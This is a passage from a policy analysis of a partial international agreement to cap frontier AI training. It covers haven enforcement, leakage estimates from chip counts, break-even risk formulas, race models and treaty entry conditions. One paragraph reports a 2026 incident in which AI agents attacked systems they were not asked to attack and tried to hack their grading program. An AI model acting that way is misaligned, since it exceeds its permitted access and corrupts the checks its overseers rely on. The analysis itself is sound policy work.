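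The pension fund puts $50 million into a $500 million investment fund registered in a third state, whose manager then invests $100 million in the laboratory. A ban on direct investment would not cover this. The American rules cover some stakes in foreign funds, but they exempt an investor that obtains a binding promise that its money will not go into a forbidden deal. The promise would change very little here, because the manager could put the pension fund's $50 million into other investments and finance the laboratory from the remaining $450 million. Members could prevent this by forbidding their investors to hold any stake in a fund that finances covered runs, and by requiring fund managers to disclose their holdings. Honest investors would then lose access to some ordinary funds, and the haven could still turn to investors from non-member states.

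The cloud company's 40 per cent stake is too small to give it control under a majority test, so it has no duty to stop the run. A lower threshold would help, but companies could adapt to that too. If firms from three member states each held 30 per cent of the data centre, they would together own 90 per cent, but none would have control. American financial sanctions deal with a similar problem by adding up the stakes of all sanctioned owners. An agreement could add up members' stakes in the same way and require each owner to vote against the run, withhold technology and staff, and sell its shares if the other owners went ahead. The sale would end the members' involvement but leave the chips in place.

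In all three cases, members can raise the laboratory's costs more reliably than they can stop it. The rules would work best if members applied them before the engineer left, the fund paid or the cloud company delivered its equipment.

### Rights, foreign laws and the will to enforce

Bans on teaching and publishing restrict academic freedom much more than a cap on large training runs does. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but consider this one necessary, because better algorithms would weaken the cap. Their draft permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. *Article VIII*, a broader version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of AI development or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

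Even with a narrower list, it would still be hard to know what is illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of named chemicals, whereas the AI draft relies on judgments such as whether a method would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change which research is restricted, with immediate effect and for up to 30 days without the council's approval. A lecturer abroad might break the law without knowing that it had changed. Members could reduce this risk by answering researchers' questions in advance and prosecuting only those who had notice of the ban.

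The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights raises a separate problem because it protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, subject to limits such as those necessary for national security. Unlike China's exit restrictions, a nationality clause lets people leave but limits what they may do afterwards. Paying people to stay would be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom hundreds are critical to frontier development. Paying 500 people $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than a sixth of what Huawei's Horinger site has cost so far. A rich haven could offer more, but many people would probably prefer a legal job at home.

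A host state may order a company to do what its home state forbids. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European subsidiaries and licensees of American firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to honour their contracts, and the United States lifted the measures within five months. Since 1996, EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Even so, large European firms such as Total left Iran in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions, because they had more to lose in America. So companies often obey the government that controls the larger market, whatever the host's law requires. This would help an agreement whose members include large economies, though it would not sway a company owned by the haven's government.

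China is seeking this reach for its own laws while resisting it from other governments. Its draft law on cross-border corruption, published in August 2026, would cover Chinese citizens and the foreign entities of Chinese companies. It would also forbid people to help foreign governments enforce anti-corruption laws inside China, though Morrison Foerster's *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that other Chinese laws already contain similar bans. If China stayed outside an AI agreement, members could expect little help in gathering evidence there.

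The record on bribery suggests that many members would rarely enforce such clauses, and a few never would. An AI agreement would have fewer people to watch, since a frontier project needs scarce engineers, a large cluster and a lot of money. It could also reward insiders who report such a project. The MIRI draft would void confidentiality agreements that prevent these reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That might encourage an engineer in a haven to come forward during the training run, while members could still cut off supplies or pressure the owners.

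## How large leakage from an AI agreement could be

Penalties on engineers, funds and parent companies make a haven's project more expensive, but they matter less if the haven already has enough compute to carry it out. Leakage from an AI agreement can't be measured because no such agreement exists, but published estimates of chips and training runs allow a rough calculation, which readers can repeat with other inputs.

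### What a frontier project needs

The largest training runs of 2026 probably took about 10²⁷ operations. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly that figure. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3×10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, so models near the frontier may differ tenfold in the compute they need.

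One H100 running for a year at a third of its rated speed (one chip-year) performs about 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations therefore takes 100,000 chip-years, or 200,000 H100s for six months. The LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* halves the time to three months by assuming less precise arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast.

At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, such a run costs $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion, or about half that with the faster arithmetic. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* gives a lower figure, hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, but it counts only a share of the hardware's cost and covers only models in Epoch AI's database.

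*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI developers. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of the R&D compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its rival MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took the rest. At those ratios, a final run costing $1 billion implies an R&D compute budget of $4 billion to $10 billion. A follower should be able to skip some experiments by copying what worked for the leader, which would raise the final run's share. MiniMax's ratio fits this but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

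Developers also need chips to serve their customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and running models. If a tenth of the research half went into final training runs, that would equal about 87,000 H100s running for a year, or 9×10²⁶ operations, which is close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra.

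### How fast the need falls

Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, even though staying at the frontier gets more expensive. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is nearly a threefold fall each year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

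Suppose developing a capability takes 10²⁷ operations and costs $1 billion today, and the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. Today the work would take 200,000 H100s six months. After one year it would take 67,000 H100s the same time, which is fewer than the number of H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site. After three years it would take 7,400. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost to about $11 million after three years.

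The historical rate may not hold under an agreement, because it comes from a period when the leading developers were free to experiment at ever larger scale, and members might restrict such research. But Anthropic's smaller runs suggest that recent progress in methods has been fast. The price of running a model of fixed performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. That is a poor guide to the cost of training one, however.

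### The calculation

Suppose an agreement takes effect at the start of 2027 and stops all covered runs in member states. Without it, the members' best developer would have finished a run of 5×10²⁷ operations at the end of 2027, five times the size of the largest in 2026. If methods improve threefold during the year, the same model would have taken 1.5×10²⁸ operations with the methods of late 2026. An outside project has to meet that need:

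Operations needed after t years = 1.5×10²⁸ / 3ᵗ

The compute it can use is

Operations available = (chips already there + new supply + rented capacity) × share used for one run × 10²²

The share matters because no project gets every chip in a country. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that one company could gather 10 to 40 per cent of the existing supply. If an outside project has 20 per cent and spends a fifth of its computing time on the final run, the share is 4 per cent. The project cannot make up for too few chips by training for many years, since Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic.

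The world will have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Nvidia's 2026 output will add 23 million, and Google and others will add several million more. Based on the shares given earlier, about 36 million of the total will be in the United States and 9 million will be outside both the United States and China.

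The table gives a central assumption for each input, with a range in brackets. Chips are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Input | Members: United States and allies, without China | Members: United States, China and the chip-supplying states |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside at the end of 2026 | 3 (2–5) | 2 (1–4.5) |
| New supply each year | 1 (0.5–3) | 0.2 (0–0.5) |
| Rented capacity | 0.3 (0–0.7) | 0 |
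| Share used for one run | 4% (1–10%) | 2% (1–4%) |

If China is outside the agreement, the 3 million chips are China's stock at the end of 2025 plus Huawei's output in 2026. The new supply is Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese memory, and the rented capacity is about half of the known rentals. Other non-members are left out because they depend on members for chips.

If China is in the agreement, the figure of 2 million chips outside it is more of a guess. It assumes that the supplier states hold half of the 9 million chips, and that American companies operate 56 per cent of the other half and obey the agreement. New supply comes only from smuggling. The share is lower because the remaining chips are scattered over many countries.

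The results, in units of 10²⁷ operations, are:

| End of year | Needed | Available with China outside | Available with China inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| 2027 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 2028 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 2029 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 2030 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 0.56 |

### The United States and its allies, without China

A Chinese project could train the forgone model in about October 2028, so the agreement gains 10 months. The gain ranges from nothing, if every supply input is at the unfavourable end of its range, to about 28 months if every input is at the favourable end.

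Calculating the leakage rate requires an estimate of what members give up. The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the total could have grown to around 20 million by the end of 2026. If 5 per cent of that compute would have gone into final runs, as in the OpenAI example, members forgo about a million chip-years in 2027.

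Suppose China would have put 1 per cent of its compute into its own largest run without the agreement, and puts in 4 per cent once it sees a chance to take the lead. By the end of 2027 that is a rise from 43,000 to 172,000 chip-years, so

L = 129,000 / 1,000,000 ≈ 13%

With the unfavourable supply figures, the leakage rate is nearly 80 per cent. If China carries on as planned, the rate is zero and the delay is 23 months. The members therefore lose more than half of that delay at a leakage rate of only 13 per cent.

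### The United States, China and the chip-supplying states

If China and the supplier states join the agreement, the outside project needs until January 2030, a delay of 25 months (range 9 to 43). If no outsider would have attempted such a run without the agreement, the leakage rate is about 4 per cent, or 20 per cent with the unfavourable figures.

These delays apply if the outside project has methods as good as the members would have had. A haven with no frontier developer of its own would probably have worse ones. If methods outside improve only twofold a year, the delay is about 44 months with China in the agreement and 20 months with China outside it.

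Chips hidden inside member states could matter as much as chips in the haven. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the 2 million assumed to be outside the agreement. Using them for a training run covered by the agreement would be secret cheating rather than leakage, but it would end the delay just as surely.

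### A group without the United States

If the United States stays outside, its developers finish the training run on schedule and the agreement causes no delay, even if every member complies. Developers in member states could also rent computing power from American cloud companies, so the leakage rate on the members' small cuts might approach 100 per cent.

Such a group would give up little. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers could pool their resources to build their own frontier models. The European part of that plan includes five gigafactories, not yet built, with at least 100,000 chips each, or at least half a million in total. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

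A group that included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to the United States. But the late-2027 training run needs 500,000 chip-years, only 1.4 per cent of the annual capacity of the American chip stock. A run five times larger a year later would need 7 per cent, so the embargo would start to matter only then. The existing chips would still be usable, since IFP, an American think tank, finds that past generations stayed in use for frontier training for about four years. The United States would also have many ways to retaliate against the suppliers.

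### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time for the agreement without China, where the central delay is 10 months.

| Input | Low and high values | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the late-2027 run | 5×10²⁶ and 10²⁸ | 0 and 16 |
| Share of outside compute used for one run | 1% and 10% | 23 and 1 |
| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold | 24 and 3 |
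| Chips already outside | 2 million and 5 million | 12 and 7 |
| New supply each year | 0.5 million and 3 million | 12 and 5 |
| Rented capacity | 0 and 0.7 million | 10 and 9 |

The delay depends most on the size of the run, how far the outsider concentrates its chips, and how fast methods improve. Chip supply matters less over such a short period because better methods cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year, while supply rises by less than a third. If methods stopped improving, the outside project would need more than thirty years to accumulate enough chips at the central rate of supply. Limits on research and on the spread of methods do much damage to academic freedom, but they could therefore preserve the delay more than a tighter ban on rentals would.

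The uncertainty about the size of the training run is the most awkward one for negotiators. If frontier capabilities need only a tenth of the assumed compute, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests they sometimes do, the delay disappears if China is outside the agreement and shrinks to about a month if China joins.

### Published estimates of delay

The simplest method is to measure how far behind outsiders are now. Scher and colleagues did this and estimated a lag of six months for an American pause and a couple of years for one that included China. The calculation above uses a different method and gives similar figures, but its central inputs are so uncertain that the match only weakly supports either estimate. A comparison of released models reflects everything that affects performance, including skill and data, but cannot show what followers would do once the leaders had stopped.

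Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It uses forecasts of chip supply to argue that tighter controls on chips and on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, and it does not show how it calculated the lead in months from a shortage of chips. Its estimate also assumes that American developers keep going, so a pause would use up that lead.

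Simulations of AI progress give the smallest numbers, but they estimate how much a rule slows the developers who follow it, rather than leakage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A six-week pause in pretraining alone would add only 2 or 3 days of delay, because other research would continue.

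*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, so they don't independently confirm each other.

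These rules slow members by less than the estimated American lead, so the United States might be able to adopt them alone without being overtaken. Longer delays need more members. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead over China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it is not evidence that a real agreement would last ten years.

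### Compared with carbon and mining

The central leakage rates of 4 and 13 per cent are below the average of 27 per cent in models of carbon pricing, and below the quarter to a half that China's ban on cryptocurrency mining seems to have caused. The comparison is rough, because the AI rates depend on assumed responses, while researchers measured where the mining went. A low rate is still plausible in the first year or two, because new data centres take time to build and members could stop chips from leaving, which China did not do with its mining machines.

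The low rate depends on members keeping chips from leaving. If a tenth of the American chip stock went to China before the agreement took effect, capacity outside the agreement would more than double, and the delay with China outside the agreement would fall from 10 months to less than five.

Leakage could grow after that, much as investment abroad builds up after a carbon price is introduced, because the outsider would have had time to finish data centres, train engineers and expand its own chip production. But the leakage rate would rise only if outside training grew faster than the training members were forgoing. Worldwide chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the forgone training grew as fast, the rate could stay low even as the outside project kept reaching capabilities that members had forgone.

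## Whether leakage can make a partial agreement worse than none

An agreement reduces danger when a member stops a training run, but leakage adds some back when a non-member starts one. If training outside the agreement is much more dangerous than training inside it, a little leakage could cancel the benefit of a large cut in members' training. This is true only under certain conditions, though critics of partial agreements often take it for granted.

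### The break-even condition

Let each unit of training inside the agreement carry one unit of danger, and each unit outside carry h units. Members cut their training by R. At a leakage rate of L, training outside rises by L × R, so

Change in danger = −R + (h × L × R) = R × (L × h − 1)

The agreement makes the world more dangerous when L × h, the leakage rate multiplied by the relative danger of outside training, is greater than 1. If leakage is 30 per cent and outside training is twice as dangerous as training inside the agreement, L × h is 0.6, and leakage cancels 60 per cent of the benefit. If outside training is four times as dangerous, L × h is 1.2, and total danger rises by a fifth of the amount that members removed.

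If leakage from an agreement without China were 13 per cent, the central estimate, training outside the agreement would have to be almost eight times as dangerous as training inside it before the agreement did harm. If leakage were nearly 80 per cent, the unfavourable estimate, outside training would have to be only about 1.3 times as dangerous.

The formula leaves out programmes that non-members would have run anyway, and an agreement could make those more dangerous too. A government might hide its laboratory, or tell it to skip safety tests because it now has a chance of taking the lead. Suppose that members cut their training from 100 units to 40 while non-members expand from 20 to 35, which is 25 per cent leakage. If a non-member unit is four times as dangerous as a member unit throughout (h = 4), total danger stays at 180. If the agreement raises h from 2 to 4, total danger rises from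 140 to 180.

### When the first project decides the outcome

Adding up danger makes sense for harms that grow with the amount of training, such as fraud using many moderately capable models. It doesn't work if most of the danger comes from the first project to cross some threshold, such as building a model that can do AI research by itself, because the danger then depends on who crosses it first, when, and how well prepared everyone else is.

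Suppose that without an agreement, a developer in a member state would be the first to cross the threshold, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Under the agreement, an outsider is the first to cross, but at a later date, so people have more time to improve safety methods and defences. Suppose also that each extra year reduces the risk by a third, whoever builds the model. The delays in the table are the central estimates given earlier for agreements without and with China.

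| Outsider's risk with no extra time | After 10 months (China outside) | After 25 months (China inside) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (h = 1) | 7% | 4% |
| 20% (h = 2) | 14% | 9% |
| 40% (h = 4) | 29% | 17% |

The agreement does harm if the risk under it is above 10 per cent. If the outsider is twice as dangerous (h = 2), the agreement does harm without China and some good with it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a year of preparation reduces the risk by one-third, which is an invented figure. To break even at the same h, a year of preparation would have to reduce the risk by 56 per cent if the delay is 10 months, but by only 28 per cent if it is 25 months.

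In this case, a small leakage rate can determine whether a partial agreement is worse than none. With China outside the agreement and no leakage, the delay would be 23 months and the risk about 9 per cent. Leakage of 13 per cent shortens the delay to 10 months and raises the risk to 14 per cent, although L × h is only 0.26.

But the table's figures also depend on the assumption that the first project to succeed safely can protect the world from later, careless ones. If it can't, the outsider is a danger even when it comes second. In the example without an agreement, the member's developer would cross with a 10 per cent risk, and the outsider would follow 23 months later with a risk of about 9 per cent. The combined risk is about 18 per cent, which is higher than the 14 per cent under the partial agreement. The case against a partial agreement therefore depends on the leader being able to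 use its success to stop everyone else or defend against them.

### The argument that a partial agreement does harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected that a pause would benefit China. That September the researcher Nora Belrose argued that research would move to countries with laxer rules, and that capabilities might jump when the pause ended.

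In October 2025, the same institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The think tank pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after that call. It argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

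Politicians now make the same argument. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September 2026, arguing that the country would lose its edge over China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raises the same objection even to a slower pace.

These critics mostly assert that the lead would disappear and that this would be dangerous. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants an agreement, explains more fully how a partial one could go wrong. The team concedes that if only some states join, careful developers will hold back while careless ones continue. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it may rush to build it. Members would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage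 would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

Some dangers build up more slowly. Members could secretly move research to unmonitored places in non-member states, and even the suspicion of this would damage trust. Companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Members would also have to monitor every non-member, and small countries may decline to join to avoid sharing the cost.

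A rushed end to the agreement could be more dangerous than the race it interrupted. If members kept buying chips for permitted work and their stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have about six times as many after two years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, each chip would achieve nine times as much. Developers could then start runs with more than 50 times the effective computing power of those they had stopped. This is an upper estimate, because an agreement might restrict research and chip sales. Without an agreement, the same growth would happen in smaller steps, and developers could learn from the models they built along the way.

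### The argument for going ahead without everyone

The MIRI team responds to its own list mainly by arguing that a non-member without a large stock of chips cannot finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that careless companies there could not undercut their own, and would offer new members the use of their computing clusters. Wealthier members would pay much of the early cost of monitoring.

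The reply is fairly convincing if China is a member, and the team treats Chinese membership as essential. It applies much less to an agreement without China, which would face a state with its own chip industry and capable developers. The team also points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a state that defies such rules. Iran's example supports the argument that outside pressure can delay such a state, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

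Delay can be worthwhile even if an outsider finishes first, as the 7 per cent in the table shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He did not think so in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so developers would have had little to study during a pause. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal about what goes wrong.

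Amodei nevertheless opposes a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and AI can be built safely. He prefers to slow American development while keeping export controls on China and seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

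Pacing avoids the break-even problem only while the lead lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its present speed, the United States could delay by up to seven months without losing first place. It could delay less if Chinese developers sped up, and more if they slowed down because they had nothing to copy.

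Lifland would reverse Amodei's order and have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered, Lifland thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Because the partial pause would be temporary, at worst the American lead would shrink by several months, provided the government noticed in time that China was not going to stop.

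Another reply is that being first may be worth less than assumed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems, which rapid, careless development makes less likely. It adds that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, might prevent any country from getting far ahead, though it grants that developers could learn to defend themselves. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too.

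### What the theory of unilateral restraint assumes

The standard economic warning about acting alone comes from Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991). In Hoel's model, each country chooses how much pollution to cut, and it pays for its own cuts but benefits from everyone's. One country then cuts more than its narrow self-interest requires.

The others respond by cutting less, because the air is already cleaner and further cuts are worth less to them. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out the size of the response:

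Slope of the response = B″ / (C″ − B″)

B″, which is negative, measures how fast the benefit of further cuts falls, and C″, which is positive, measures how fast their cost rises. If B″ is −1 and C″ is 3, the slope is −0.25, so when one country cuts an extra 60 units, the other cuts 15 units less, which is 25 per cent leakage. The slope always lies between 0 and −1, so this response alone can never fully offset the cut.

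Hoel found that total pollution could still rise if the countries later negotiated. A country that will make cuts anyway has less to offer in exchange for cuts by others, so the final deal may be weaker. The same reasoning applies to an AI leader that pauses before talking to China. But a leader that announces a limited-length pause, as Lifland suggests, could still offer to extend it.

The pollution model makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI. It treats a tonne as equally harmful wherever it comes from, so h is 1, and it assumes that a country pollutes more when others pollute less. A government that funds frontier AI because it fears falling behind might instead cut back when its rival stops. The second assumption can fail even in climate policy. In a model with trade, Copeland and Taylor found that cuts by rich countries could lead poorer ones to cut as well.

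Brandt adds a reason why others might copy restraint. Suppose one country privately learns that cutting pollution is cheap, and that costs are similar everywhere. Every country wants others to cut, so an announcement would persuade nobody, but an expensive cut would be evidence. For AI, the hidden information could be about danger rather than cost. If a leading developer gave up a valuable model after seeing how it behaved internally, rivals would get evidence of danger that they could not easily get otherwise. The signal would be weaker if rivals suspected another motive. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to go first is the one that most hopes others will follow, which also makes it the most likely to be disappointed.

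### What models of a race assume

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if the team is indifferent to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

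If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, then

Risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

When μ and e are both 1, five teams face a risk of 80 per cent. If three of them joined an agreement and stopped, the risk would fall to 50 per cent. A partial agreement helps in this version because teams with fewer rivals are under less pressure to cut corners.

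The result can reverse when teams know one another's capabilities. The strongest team then wins, and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.35, the leader is 0.5 ahead and the risk is 50 per cent. If the leader stops, the second team is only 0.05 ahead of the third, and the risk rises to 95 per cent. If the second team stops instead, the leader is 0.55 ahead of the third, so it chooses a higher safety level and the risk falls to 45 per cent.

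This supports the critics' worry about an agreement that binds only the front-runner. But the danger in the model comes entirely from competition, because every team dislikes disaster equally and knows the risk it is taking. If the agreement left only one team outside, that team would have no rival and, in the model, would take every precaution. Few people on either side of the debate would count on that. The model also leaves out time, so a delay cannot make anyone in it better prepared.

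Roussel and colleagues model the contest as one between two states and assume that a catastrophe would harm a state more than victory would benefit it. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to maximise safety. In a situation they call Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and still expects to win, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. When the two are nearly level and fear each other more than catastrophe, both race.

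In this model, a state that pauses can still win, because pausing only slows it down. Subversion therefore resembles a leader slowing itself down more than a treaty that stops the leader altogether. It shows that a leader with a large enough lead can benefit from restraint even if its rival makes no matching promise.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about h. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, in which case a careful developer is not much safer than a careless one and almost any delay helps. Amodei thinks good practices can make the risk very small. If so, it matters a great deal who builds the technology, and there is more reason to fear a partial agreement.

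No one has measured h. A 2026 incident at OpenAI, which would be covered by any agreement that included the United States, is one piece of evidence against a high value. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. These incidents show that leading American developers are far from safe, but without comparable records from Chinese developers, they can't show which country's developers are safer.

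The sharpness of the threshold is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research produce a vastly superhuman system within months or a few years. Amodei describes AI's role in building its successors as a broad spectrum, from writing routine code to designing the next model without human help. If capabilities and harms grow gradually along that spectrum, the L × h rule is a reasonable guide and a partial cut is probably worth making, but the dates matter more if there is a sudden jump.

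Whether China would copy American restraint is perhaps the hardest question to settle in advance. *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, suggests that Chinese developers depend so heavily on public American models that slowing those models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The post calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Alibaba's investment is weak evidence that China would not copy American restraint, because the 2025 statement did not bind any American company to stop.

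The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see both the American slowdown and the refusal to slow down as ways of containing China. Amodei's plan gives them some grounds for this view, since the United States would seek China's cooperation on safety while withholding chips. The export controls that protect members from being overtaken may therefore make outsiders less likely to see the members' restraint as a sign that AI is dangerous.

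### Limits that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only once enough states have joined, so the first to join do not have to act alone. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

An AI agreement could use shares of computing power in the same way. With 72 per cent of AI chips in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, the two countries together would fall short of an 85 per cent condition, but the United States and everyone except China would meet it. Only a condition above 90 per cent would guarantee that both had joined. Shares of computing power also understate the importance of supplier states such as the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, so the treaty might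 have to name some of them.

If a treaty can take effect only after certain named states ratify it, each of those states has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by industrialised countries that together produced a set share of the group's emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gained a strong bargaining position and did not ratify until 2004.

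Waiting also gives developers time to rush their largest training runs and outsiders time to stockpile chips. Members could reduce both problems by starting chip export controls, registers of data centres and notice of large runs at once, since none of these requires a member to give up its lead. The cap on training would wait until the coverage condition is met.

An entry condition offers no protection if an outsider catches up later or a member leaves. Finke, who assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries, recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation works out when limits could safely be relaxed. A member could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre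 so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready.

Leaving out an exit clause might not keep members in. The general law of treaties allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But an exit clause can start the rush it is meant to prevent, if one member's notice convinces the others that a race has begun. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice by a single power ended the treaty for everyone within two years. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

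A cap tied to outsiders' progress would be less abrupt. Members could agree to stay only slightly ahead of the best outside model, and raise the limit when inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was getting close. No member would need to leave the agreement to keep up. But the most determined non-member would set the pace, and members would have to estimate the strength of its unreleased models.

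Members can also try to lower h, rather than L, by making outside projects safer. They could publish methods for testing and controlling models while keeping methods for training stronger ones secret, and warn non-members about accidents. The United States and China have already agreed on an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed. In the example with 30 per cent leakage, halving h from 4 to 2 would turn a harmful agreement into a useful one without stopping any runs abroad. But some safety methods also make models more capable, so members would have to choose what to share.
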